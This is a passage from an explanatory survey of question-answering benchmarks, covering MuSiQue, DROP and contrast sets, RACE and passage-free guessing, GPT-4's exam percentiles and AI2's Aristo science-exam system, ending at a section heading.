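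The test set shares no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph with the training set, a precaution that mattered even more than the filter. Because chains can share links, a random division would put many of the same single-step questions in both sets. When Trivedi and colleagues tried a random division for comparison, the network's score rose from 42.3 to 87.3, and a version that was not given the question scored 69.5.

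They also made a stricter version that includes each question twice, once without the paragraphs needed for one of the steps, which makes it unanswerable. A system earns credit only if it recognises which of the two it can answer. The single-paragraph system's score fell to 2.3, and the best system's to 34.8.

Researchers still used HotpotQA and MuSiQue in 2026. *KGCaRe* (2026) tests systems on 500 HotpotQA questions, and *ConRAG* (2026) includes MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses MuSiQue's recorded steps for training. A language model answers the single-step questions in order, with each earlier answer filled in, before it attempts the full question.

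### DROP: counting, sorting and subtracting

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) went back to one passage per question. The name stands for "Discrete Reasoning Over the content of Paragraphs", and the reasoning consists of operations such as counting, sorting, adding and subtracting. The team searched Wikipedia for passages with many numbers and found that reports of American football games and history articles worked best.

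In one football report, kickers for Denver and Carolina take turns scoring, and the question is "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" To answer it, a system has to do three things:

1. Find every field goal. Matt Prater kicks one from 43 yards, and John Kasay kicks three, from 39, 44 and 42 yards.
2. Count them for each kicker, which gives Prater 1 and Kasay 3.
3. Choose the kicker with the higher count, John Kasay.

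BiDAF, the attention network from the SQuAD contest, answered "Matt Prater". His name appears next to a field goal in the passage, so a program that matches text could choose it.

Subtraction was the most common operation, at 29% of a sample of 350 questions. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. The correct answer, $4.3 million, does not appear in the passage, and BiDAF gave the sale price instead.

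Online workers wrote DROP's questions while BiDAF ran in the background, and they could submit only questions that BiDAF answered incorrectly. The finished set has 96,567 questions.

Dua and colleagues also made the F1 score stricter. Under SQuAD's rule, "43 yards" would score 0.5 when the right answer is "44 yards". In DROP, an answer with the wrong number scores zero.

After training on DROP, BiDAF had an F1 of 27.5 and BERT, which had just passed the human score on SQuAD, had 32.7. The human score on DROP was 96.4, based on 560 questions that the researchers answered themselves. Because they knew exactly what kind of answer the test expected, their score is harder to match than the SQuAD one, which came from hurried paid workers.

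Much of the 64-point gap reflected the kinds of answer BERT could give, so the gap overstates how badly it read. In the form used for SQuAD, BERT could only select a stretch of the passage as its answer, and for 45% of the training questions no stretch of the passage is the right answer. On the development questions, its F1 was 70.1 when the answer was a single piece of text and 14.8 when the answer was a number.

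Dua and colleagues' own network, NAQANet, could answer by marking text in the passage, marking text in the question, choosing a count from 0 to 9, or adding and subtracting numbers from the passage. To add or subtract, it assigned every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero. In the painting example, the right choice is a plus for 16.3, a minus for 12 and a zero for everything else. During training, the network received only the final answers, so it had to learn from whichever calculations happened to produce them.

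NAQANet reached 47.0, and some of its mistakes were near misses. In one passage, a battle in 1683 marked the start of a 15-year war, and the question was when the war ended. The answer is 1683 + 15 = 1698, but NAQANet subtracted 15 instead and answered 1668.

In August 2019, five months after DROP's release, *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* introduced MTMSN, a system that combined BERT with a separate way of producing each type of answer. It scored about 80 on DROP.

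### Small edits that change the answer

Four of DROP's six creators then helped to test how well such a score measured reasoning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that DROP's question writers had habits that a system could learn. For example, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the passage. Test questions by the same writers share these patterns, so a system can raise its score by learning them.

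Gardner and colleagues therefore edited existing test questions and passages by hand to make contrast sets. Each set consists of an original question and one or more slightly altered versions, usually with a different right answer.

For DROP, the researchers added a step of reasoning, reversed part of the meaning by changing "shortest" to "longest", or changed the order of events. In one DROP passage, King Charles travels to Castile in 1517 and to Barcelona in 1518, and the question asks which he visited first. Swapping the two dates would change the answer from Castile to Barcelona but leave almost every word in place.

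MTMSN's F1 fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the 947 edited questions. It answered every question correctly, including the original, in only 39% of the 623 sets.

The system had an F1 of 67.5 on edited questions that were harder because they had an extra step, but only 47.3 on those with reordered events, which need no more reasoning than the originals. The extra steps therefore do not explain the result. The system seems to have relied on the usual order of events more than on the dates.

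The researchers also answered the original and edited questions themselves for four of the other collections they had edited, and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited ones. They did not do this for DROP, so its edited questions may be somewhat harder for people too. They note that contrast sets can reveal a weakness but cannot rule one out, because nobody can write every possible variation.

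### Language models, and a scoring program that failed

MTMSN and its rivals had trained on tens of thousands of DROP questions, but large language models could attempt the test with only a few solved examples in their prompts. In HyperAI's *Question Answering On Drop Test*, a list of published scores, GPT-3 has an F1 of 36.5 with 32 examples, GPT-4 has 80.9 with three, and Google's PaLM 2 has 85.0. The highest entry shown there is QDGAT, an ensemble designed for questions about numbers. Codesota, another such list, includes more recent models but marks their scores as unverified.

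| System | Year | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2019 | 32.7 | Dua and colleagues |
| NAQANet | 2019 | 47.0 | Dua and colleagues |
| MTMSN | 2019 | 79.9 | Gardner and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 36.5 | HyperAI |
| QDGAT (ensemble) | 2020 | 88.4 | HyperAI |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 80.9 | HyperAI |
| PaLM 2 | 2023 | 85.0 | HyperAI |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 2025 | 87.8 | Codesota |
| HRM-Text-1B | 2026 | 82.3 | Codesota |
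| People (DROP's creators) | 2019 | 96.4 | Dua and colleagues |

The systems differed in how much training and how many examples they had, so small differences in the table mean little. All of them scored at least eight points lower than DROP's creators did.

In 2023 the software company Hugging Face added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. According to the company's article *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the great majority of models had an F1 below 10. Such low scores were hard to believe, because a network given only DROP's questions, without the passages, had scored 8.6 in 2019. The scores were low because the scoring method failed to recognise correct answers.

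Under DROP's strict rule for numbers, such a fault can make a correct answer score zero. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model writes "10" but then continues onto another line. A person would accept the answer, but a scoring program that fails to separate the 10 from the text after it finds no matching number.

DROP is not among the six tests in the ranking's second version, whose columns appear in a user's forum post, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*. The second version also had scoring problems, this time in mathematics. Hugging Face announced in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) that it had re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted.

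Some developers kept using DROP after others had stopped. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* lists it among the reasoning tests for Tülu 3, a language model trained in the summer of 2024. The latest score in the table, for HRM-Text-1B, is from 2026.

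## RACE, SAT and LSAT: exam passages written for students

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected reading questions that teachers had written for the English exams of Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, whereas HotpotQA and DROP used questions written to be hard for the programs of the day. By 2023, OpenAI was reporting its language models' scores on American exams for admission to college (the SAT), law school (the LSAT) and graduate school (the GRE).

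### Questions by English teachers

Lai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University downloaded about 520,000 questions from three public Chinese websites. They kept only questions with four options and removed duplicate passages and anything that depended on a picture, a table or underlining. That left 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages. The passages include news, stories and advertisements, and average 322 words.

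In one story, a mailman brings Alice a letter in the days when the receiver had to pay the postage. She looks at the envelope and hands the letter back, saying she cannot afford it. After a stranger pays, she explains that her fiancé had put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work. One question is why she handed the letter back. A program that matches words would choose "she had no money to pay the postage", but the right answer is that she already knew what was written in the letter.

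The team had online workers sort 500 questions by what it took to answer them, using nearly the same categories as Chen and colleagues used for CNN. The SQuAD figures come from the NewsQA paper.

| What the question required | CNN | SQuAD | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 13% | 40% | 16% |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 41% | 34% | 19% |
| Reasoning from one sentence | 19% | 9% | 33% |
| Combining several sentences | 2% | 12% | 26% |
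| Ambiguous or not answerable | 25% | 5% | 6% |

Unlike SQuAD, RACE also asks what the best title would be or how the author feels about something.

On RACE, the word-matching program from MCTest scored 32.2%, against 25% for guessing. Chen and colleagues' network, which had scored 73.6% on CNN, scored 43.3%. The best network that Lai and colleagues tried scored 44.1%.

Online workers scored 73.3% overall, with 85.1% on the middle-school questions and 69.4% on the high-school ones. Because some workers might not have read the longer passages carefully, Lai and colleagues also gave a "ceiling" for human performance of 94.5%, the share of questions they judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer. Nobody had scored 94.5% on the test, and neither figure comes from the pupils who sat the exams.

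The RACE paper gives a human score as the goal and says that "we still have a long way to go" before machines match human reading, but it doesn't predict when they will.

### From 44% to 91%

Language models closed most of the gap within three years. The table combines results from the papers with two lists of published scores, HyperAI's *Reading Comprehension On Race* and Papers With Code 2's *Reading Comprehension on RACE*.

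| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Gated-Attention Reader | 44.1% |
| October 2018 | GPT, fine-tuned with reading strategies | 63.8% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | 83.2% |
| September 2019 | Megatron-BERT (ensemble) | 90.9% |
| November 2020 | ALBERT (ensemble), Tencent | 91.4% |

In October 2018, the best single system in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies* still scored almost ten points below the online workers. Less than a year later, Megatron-BERT, a much larger version of BERT, scored more than 17 points above them.

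Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2020) set the record of November 2020 in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with Single-choice Decision and Transfer Learning*. Earlier networks had compared the four options, but theirs scored each one separately as right or wrong and chose the highest-scoring option. This let them train it on questions from other collections, including SQuAD 2.0, that have no wrong options to compare. They also added about 446,000 training examples from the web, which raised their single network's score from 90.0% to 90.7%. They do not describe checking whether these examples included RACE's test questions.

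The top score had risen by only half a point in 14 months. If 94.5% was the ceiling, systems still had about three points to gain, but later work suggests the ceiling was lower.

Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, asked online workers whether each of 648 RACE questions had exactly one correct answer. Three people judged each question, and for 18.3% of the questions all three said no. Lai and colleagues had put the figure at 5.5%. To estimate a new ceiling, Berzak and colleagues counted a valid question as 1 and an invalid one as

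1 ÷ average number of options that the judges considered correct

For example, if the judges thought on average that two options were correct, even a perfect reader could only guess between them, so the question counts as 0.5. When they thought no option was correct, the researchers treated all four as equally good, which gives 0.25. This gave a ceiling of 88.8%. Twelve university students who answered RACE questions in a laboratory scored 84.7%.

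The last two systems in the table both score above 88.8%, perhaps partly because that figure is a rough estimate from a small sample. These systems had also trained on about 88,000 RACE questions. They may have learned which option the exam writers tended to prefer when more than one was defensible, which would raise their scores without showing much about how well they read.

In *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) checked 3,424 of RACE's high-school test questions by hand. Only 200 had no fault in the passage, the question or the options, and 1,326 had no severe fault. Their standard was strict, since even a spelling mistake could count as severe, and readers could no doubt answer many of the faulty questions. More seriously, 283 questions had options that overlapped in meaning. Lai and colleagues had expected RACE's questions to be cleaner than those from online workers because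 exam writers had produced them.

### Choosing an answer without the passage

A reader who has not seen the passage should do no better than guess. To test this, Berzak and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, on RACE with the passages removed. It answered 47.1% of the test questions correctly, more than any system in the 2017 paper had scored with the passages. When they removed the questions too, leaving only the four options, it still scored 40.0%.

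Online workers who saw only the question and the options scored 39.3%. Part of what RoBERTa exploited was therefore available to people as well.

Berzak and colleagues also wrote their own test, OneStopQA, to make guessing harder. It has 486 questions on articles from the *Guardian*. In every question, one wrong option reflects a misreading of the relevant part of the text, another refers to a different part, and the third sounds plausible but has no support in the text.

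*World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different language model on RACE++, an extended version of RACE. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

| Test | Who answered | Without passage | With passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | RoBERTa | 47.1% | 82.9% |
| RACE | Online workers | 39.3% | 74.8% |
| OneStopQA | RoBERTa | 37.2% | 86.0% |
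| OneStopQA | Online workers | 31.9% | 80.7% |
| RACE++ | ELECTRA | 57.3% | 85.0% |

One way to compare these rates with guessing is to imagine a test-taker who knows some of the answers without the passage and guesses the rest. If *k* is the share of answers they know, their score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

A test-taker who knew about 29% of the answers and guessed the rest at random from four options would match RoBERTa's 47.1% on RACE. The equivalent share is 19% for the online workers and 43% for ELECTRA on RACE++. In practice, a test-taker is more likely to rule out one or two options than to know the answer outright.

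Liusie and colleagues give the example "Mina's sister's name is ____", with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Anyone can rule out David. To measure how far a system has narrowed the options down, they used the probability *p*(i) that it gives to each option:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*(i) log₂ *p*(i)

effective number of options = 2^*H*

If a system gives each of the four options a probability of 25%, *H* is 2 and the effective number is 4. If it gives two options 50% each, *H* is 1 and the effective number is 2. An effective number close to 1 means that the system gives almost all the probability to one option without having seen the passage.

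They then asked three graduate students to answer 200 of the questions without the passages: the 100 on which the system was most certain and the 100 on which it was least certain. The students scored 91.7% on the first group and 31.7% on the second. The system was evidently using general knowledge that people also have, at least on the questions where it was most certain.

Across RACE as a whole, however, Berzak and colleagues found that people and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on only 18% of questions. That is about the overlap expected if their guesses were unrelated (47.1% × 39.3%). The researchers suspected that RoBERTa had picked up statistical patterns in the training questions that people would hardly notice. The two findings are compatible if general knowledge is enough to answer a small group of questions and such patterns help with many of the others.

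Adding the passages raised RoBERTa's score by 36 points, so it clearly used them for many questions. But its accuracy of 82.9% on RACE does not mean that it had to understand the passage to answer 82.9% of the questions.

Systems can also guess many answers to professionally written exam questions without reading the passage. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) tested trained systems on Cambridge English exams at four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced). Without the passage, accuracy was between 48.6% and 51.4% at every level. With the passage, accuracy was 90.4% at B1 but only 56.9% at C1, a gain of just 5.5 points at that level. The harder exams were no harder to guess, so their extra difficulty seemed to come from the reading.

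Long before language models, psychologists had questioned whether SAT reading questions required the passages. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students the questions without the passages, and the students still scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better on this test too. The researchers concluded that the reading section largely measured something other than reading comprehension. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, agreed that people could answer some questions without the passages, even on carefully made exams.

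Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, re-analysed the critical studies and examined how much the other questions about a passage help test-takers. Someone who reads five questions about a missing text can often work out what it was about. According to College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, the digital SAT has shorter passages, each with a single question. Test-takers therefore no longer get clues from other questions about the same passage.

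### GPT-4's exam marks in 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave exam results for GPT-4, a general language model rather than a network fine-tuned for one test. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reprints them beside those of GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5. The approximate percentile, in brackets, is the share of human test-takers who scored lower.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
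| SAT reading and writing (maximum 800) | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) |
| LSAT (maximum 180) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE verbal (maximum 170) | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |

OpenAI found some of the exam questions in GPT-4's training data, though the model did no worse on the rest.

*Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (2024) averaged GPT-4's percentiles on those remaining questions (93, 99 and 97) to 96.3 and concluded that GPT-4 was far better than people at understanding difficult passages. The scores do not support a claim that specific, because none of them measures reading alone. The SAT section also covers writing, the GRE section includes filling gaps in sentences, and the LSAT includes logical puzzles.

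GPT-4 did less well on other questions of the same type. In *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Microsoft Bing Chatbots for GRE Test* (2023), it answered 87.3% of 157 GRE verbal questions correctly. That is about 20 mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with a score one point below the maximum.

### How a raw score becomes a percentile

An exam's raw score is usually the number of correct answers. Because some editions of an exam are harder than others, the organisation that runs it converts the raw score into a scaled score, such as 710 out of 800, that should mean the same whichever edition a person took. It then compares the scaled score with those of a group of test-takers:

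percentile = 100 × people in the group with a lower score ÷ people in the group

Treating a scaled score as a percentage of correct answers leads to false comparisons. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answered 90.91% of SAT practice questions in reading and writing correctly, and compares this with 88.75% for GPT-4. But the 88.75% is GPT-4's scaled score of 710 divided by the maximum of 800. The scale starts at 200, so the same method would turn the lowest possible score into 25%. The two figures therefore cannot show whether GPT-4o improved on GPT-4.

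A percentile also depends on who is in the comparison group. The best-documented case is the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many American states must pass to practise. It tests legal knowledge more than reading, but its percentiles work the same way. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, two law professors found that GPT-4 scored 297, well above the 273 that Arizona requires. OpenAI announced that this placed the model in about the top 10% of test-takers.

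Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that percentile to the February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez kept the score of 297 and changed the group:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th |
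| Candidates in a recent July | 69th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd |

Tech Brew (2024) reported the July figure, and Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024) quotes the first-time-candidate figure from Martínez's abstract. On the essays alone, GPT-4 scored at the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates.

In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argued that first-time candidates are the fairest comparison, unless the question is how GPT-4 compares with actual lawyers, in which case only people who passed should count. Excluding those who failed must lower GPT-4's percentile further, because they all scored below its 297. GPT-4 outscored 62 of every 100 first-time candidates. If 25 of those 100 failed, it outscored 37 of the 75 who passed, which puts it at about the 49th percentile.

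The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. GPT-4 still passed under his analysis, since 297 is enough in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. But his analysis undermines the claim that GPT-4 outperformed nine in ten candidates, at least among people taking the exam for the first time.

His correction does not apply to the SAT, LSAT or GRE, which have their own comparison groups, but those groups are also selective. People who take the LSAT generally hope to study law, so a score at the 88th percentile among them would probably rank higher among all adults.

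### AGIEval and the models of 2024

OpenAI did not publish its exam questions or GPT-4's answers, so other researchers could not check the marks directly. Zhong, Cui and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) therefore assembled AGIEval, a public set of 8,062 questions from exams including the SAT, the LSAT and the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. They left out essays and other questions that need a human marker. They compared the models with the average test-taker and, for most exams, with the top 1%.

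GPT-4 beat the average test-taker on the SAT and the LSAT, but not the top group. It scored 92.5% on the English questions of the Gaokao, which Chinese students take at the end of high school, the last stage of schooling covered by RACE's exams. AGIEval scores the LSAT's reading comprehension, logical reasoning and analytical reasoning sections separately, which shows that GPT-4 had trouble with the analytical section, where test-takers work out arrangements that satisfy a list of rules.

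The RACE team, OpenAI, and Zhong et al. compared their results with human scores rather than with predictions of the year machines would succeed. Japan's university entrance exams differ because a research project had set out in advance to pass one.

In July 2024, Meta published another comparison in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, using four official LSAT practice exams and two GRE ones.

| Model | LSAT, correct answers | GRE verbal (maximum 170) |
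|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.3% | 154 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 167 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0% | 167 |
| Llama 3 405B | 81.1% | 166 |

The LSAT figures have a margin of error of about four points, or five for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the three newer models' results are not clearly different. On GRE verbal, those models scored within four points of the maximum, slightly below the 169 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 on its own set of questions. They still answered about one in five LSAT questions wrong, but Meta's overall percentages do not show how many of those mistakes were on the reading passages.

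## Aristo: the New York school science exams

Most questions on a school science exam come without a passage, unlike the reading questions on the SAT, the LSAT and the exams in RACE. A program that takes such an exam needs another source of knowledge, and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen wanted it to learn from textbooks. He paid for two long attempts to build such a program. The second produced Aristo, which in 2019 correctly answered more than 90% of a selection of questions from New York State's Grade 8 science exams.

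### Project Halo

Allen called his goal a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could answer questions on any science and explain its answers. In 2003 his investment company, Vulcan, ran a six-month pilot in which three teams turned 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into logical rules. Most graders gave the resulting programs more than 40% on a new exam, about a 3 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement (AP) test, which American high-school students take for college credit. But the programs did not read the textbook or the exam questions themselves. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) points out that people had translated both into formal language by hand.

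The Seattle Times' *Vulcan project aims to build 'Digital Aristotle'* (February 2004) reported that Vulcan would pay three competing teams to create a computerized tutor within 30 months, or by August 2006. According to The Kurzweil Library's summary of the article, the tutor had to be able to pass AP tests in chemistry, biology and physics. Even optimists thought the full idea would take decades to perfect.

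The work continued well past 2006. *Project Halo Update* (2010) describes AURA, a system that let specialists in the three subjects enter knowledge themselves. Clark and colleagues concluded that Project Halo never found a way to acquire textbook knowledge reliably on a large scale, and that its programs could not handle questions in ordinary English. By that account, Vulcan missed its target, at least for exams in their original wording.

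In 2013 the new Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) in Seattle started again with Project Aristo, whose name suggests a young Aristotle. This time the program had to take each question exactly as it appeared on the exam and get most of its knowledge automatically from text. The team also went back to elementary school science.

### The argument over exams

Peter Clark, who managed the project, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute, wanted other researchers to adopt school exams too. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (2016), they argued that exams are easy to mark and understand, range from simple to very hard, and allow comparison with people. They preferred exams to tests written for machines, such as MCTest, because exam questions are a more natural sample of problems.

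A search engine could answer some of the questions, such as one asking for the term for the movement of soil by wind or water. Others require knowledge that people don't usually write down. One question for nine- and ten-year-olds asks which surface is best for a roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. Counting which words occur together is misleading here, because "sand" often appears near "surface" and "grass" near "race". A program needs the facts that skating requires a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth.

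Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *How to Write Science Questions that Are Easy for People* (2016) that exam writers choose questions that are hard for people, and so leave out much of what is hard for computers. No exam asks whether you can fold a watermelon, for example, because every child knows the answer. Davis proposed writing such questions specially for machines. In one of his examples, a farmer who died more than 200 years ago had a dozen horses, and the question is whether any of them might still be alive. A program can look up how long horses live, but it must also work out that the farmer and his horses were alive at the same time.

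Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test this kind of common sense indirectly. In one Grade 4 question, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical plant in a dark room, and test-takers must say what the experiment tests. To answer "light", they must know that a plant put near a window is then near the window. Davis agreed that exams sometimes test such knowledge implicitly, but thought they did so only sporadically and covered little of it. The disagreement is therefore about whether a program could get a high mark while lacking most of what a child knows.

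Neither side said when a machine would pass. Clark and Etzioni reported that Aristo scored 75% on Grade 4 questions, 63% on Grade 8 and 41% on Grade 12, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. They also reported that no system came close to passing a full Grade 4 exam. Davis came closest to giving a date when he wrote, in an October 2015 draft, that he would not be very surprised if programs could solve problems like the one about the horses in ten years.

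Clark and Etzioni also considered whether existing data-driven methods would be enough with more data and computing power. If so, they wrote, "that in itself would be a startling result".

### 59.3% in the Allen AI Science Challenge

From October 2015 to February 2016, AI2 ran an open competition on Grade 8 science questions with four options each, and offered $50,000 for first place. Schoenick, Clark and colleagues report in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (2016) that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final program. To stop anyone answering by hand, AI2 hid the 2,583 real test questions among more than 18,000 artificial ones.

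Guessing would have scored 25%, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart of Israel, reached 59.31%, and the next two entries were about one point behind.

Linhart's program searched study guides, quiz websites, open textbooks and Wikipedia for text that matched the question and each option. It then fed the search results into 15 statistical models and averaged their predictions. He estimated that search alone could reach about 55%. The rest of the score came from shortcuts, such as using the length of an answer or the presence of an option like "none of the above" as a clue.

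All three leading programs failed a question about what scientists can learn from earthquakes about the history of the planet. The correct answer is that the continents are continually moving. One of the wrong options, that dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, is also true, so a search finds plenty of support for it but doesn't show that it is unrelated to earthquakes.

The three winners agreed that scores of 80% and above would require a deeper level of reasoning with scientific knowledge. This was an expectation about method, and they gave no date for it. Aristo's result three years later tested it.

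### How Aristo chose an answer

By 2019 Aristo consisted of eight programs, called solvers, that each scored the options separately. A further program combined the scores.

The question "Infections may be caused by" has four options: mutations, microorganisms, toxic substances and climate changes. The search solver joins the question to each option and looks for a matching sentence in a collection of about 50 billion words, mostly from the web. The collection contains the sentence "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection," so "microorganisms" scores well.

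A statistical solver measures how much more often two expressions occur close together than they would by chance. For expressions *x* and *y*, the measure, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), is

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ p(*x*, *y*) ÷ (p(*x*) × p(*y*)) ]

where p is the probability of finding the expression, or both together, in a stretch of ten words. Suppose "infection" occurs in one stretch in 1,000 and "microorganisms" in one in 2,000. By chance, both would occur in one stretch in 2 million. If they actually occur together in one in 50,000, that is 40 times as often, and the PMI is high. For two unrelated words the ratio is about 1 and the PMI is about 0. The solver averages this over all pairs of expressions from the question and the option. A similar solver links the question and the option through a list of 5,000 scientific terms.

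These methods work best when some text states the answer. Other solvers combine facts, as Aristo had already done in simple cases. MIT Technology Review (2015) explained how an early version determined the season in which a rabbit's fur is thickest. It combined a study guide's statement that bears grow thicker fur in winter with the fact that rabbits are mammals.

The early versions also reasoned over tables of facts. In the 2019 version, a solver called TupleInference used short statements extracted from text by software, such as "Moon orbits planets" and "Moon is a satellite". It connected the words of a question to each option through these statements and chose the option with the best set of connections. The Multee solver estimated how strongly each of several sentences implied an option and added up the evidence. Another solver handled questions about more and less, such as whether a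 sunscreen with a lower protection factor protects the skin for longer or shorter, but there were few such questions.

The remaining two solvers, AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa, used the language models BERT and RoBERTa in three steps:

1. The search solver retrieved up to ten sentences for an option.
2. The network received these sentences, the question and the option as one sequence, and produced a single number for that option.
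3. Once all the options had a number, the solver converted the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

The AI2 team fine-tuned the networks on RACE's 87,866 training questions and then on about 9,000 science questions, so most of the training was not specifically about science. The search step made the two tasks similar by giving the networks a short passage to read before they answered.

To combine the solvers, the team first used training questions to convert each solver's raw score for an option into a probability, *c*(s), that the option was right. It then gave each solver a weight *w*(s):

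confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*b* − Σₛ *w*(s) × *c*(s)))

Suppose there are only two solvers, search with a weight of 1 and a language model with a weight of 4, and *b* is −3. If search scores one option 0.8 and the language model scores it 0.2, the confidence is about 0.20. If search scores another option 0.1 and the language model scores it 0.9, the confidence is about 0.67, so Aristo chooses the second option. Training sets the weights, so a solver that is usually right can outweigh the others.

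### 91.6% on Grade 8

Clark and colleagues tested the finished system on exams that neither they nor the program had seen during development. The Grade 12 questions come from New York's biology exam, called Living Environment.

| Test | Questions | Best solver without BERT or RoBERTa | AristoBERT | AristoRoBERTa | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | 109 | 69.7% | 86.2% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
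| Grade 8 | 119 | 69.1% | 86.6% | 88.2% | 91.6% |
| Grade 12 | 632 | 56.0% | 75.5% | 82.3% | 83.5% |

Most of Aristo's score came from its language models. On the Grade 8 exam, AristoRoBERTa alone answered 105 of the 119 questions correctly, and combining it with the other solvers raised the total to 109. The statistical solver, the best of the older methods on that test, answered about 82 correctly.

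The test had so few questions that the 91.6% score has a margin of error of about five points. Aristo's true level may not have been above 90%, but the size of the improvement is not in doubt.

Clark and colleagues compare this result with the 59.3% from the 2016 competition, but the two scores are for different questions, because AI2 had licensed the competition's questions from private companies. A better starting point is Aristo's 63% on New York's Grade 8 exams in early 2016, from which it gained about 29 points. The score was about 73% when the team adopted large language models, and most of the gain came after that.

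The 2016 winners had expected that scoring 80% would require deeper reasoning. Clark and colleagues wrote that researchers have no definition of reasoning precise enough to settle whether Aristo reasons. They concluded that it had learned something about language and the world, though not as logical rules like Project Halo's. The startling result that Clark and Etzioni had mentioned in 2016 had largely come about for this selection of questions.

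### New exams, missing questions and extra options

The team tested Aristo on the 2017 to 2019 exams, which did not exist when the project began. It scored 92.9% on Grade 4 and 93.3% on Grade 8, so it had not merely adapted to the older exams. These results do not completely rule out contamination, because New York publishes its past exams online and RoBERTa was trained on a large amount of web text.

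To look for shortcuts, the researchers trained a version of AristoRoBERTa on only the answer options, without the question or any retrieved sentences. It scored 37.8% on Grade 8 and 47.9% on Grade 12, against 25% for guessing. Clark and colleagues considered these scores low enough to show that the questions mattered. The Grade 8 score is close to the 40.0% that RoBERTa scored on RACE from the options alone, so options written by professional exam writers helped the models about as much in science as in English. They helped more on Grade 12, where the options are longer.

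The researchers also added four wrong options to every question, choosing ones that were likely to mislead the program. A single AristoRoBERTa network lost more than 40 points. After further training on questions with eight options, its average over all the tests was 59.5%, compared with 69.1% on the original questions. The drop was small on Grade 8, from 78.9% to 76.4%, and large on Grade 12, from 75.3% to 58.0%. (These scores are lower than those in the table because the experiment used one network and a simpler search.)

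Some of the mistakes looked odd. Asked for the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day, the network correctly chose "weather" when the other options were "friction", "light" and "force". It chose "gradient" when the options also included "joule", "gradient", "trench" and "add heat".

The team later examined 30 of AristoRoBERTa's mistakes by hand. In 17, the search had found nothing that supported the right answer. Another eight were on reading questions, where the answer depended on a situation described in the question. In one, a student gives samples of a fungus different amounts of garlic but the same amount of light and agar (the jelly they grow in), and the test-taker has to name the independent variable. No website describes this experiment, so searching does not help. AristoRoBERTa chose "amount of growth" instead of "amount of garlic".

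The team also tested Aristo on simple skills that the exams rarely test. It scored 94% on questions with "not", such as which of four people is not tall when the text gives everyone's height. But it scored only 6% on counting questions, such as how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk. That is worse than guessing, because Aristo kept choosing "three", which was rarely right. With training on similar questions, it could learn to answer them almost perfectly. Still, Aristo's failure at simple counting, despite scoring 91.6% on a Grade 8 exam, fits Davis's objection well.

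### The rest of the exam paper

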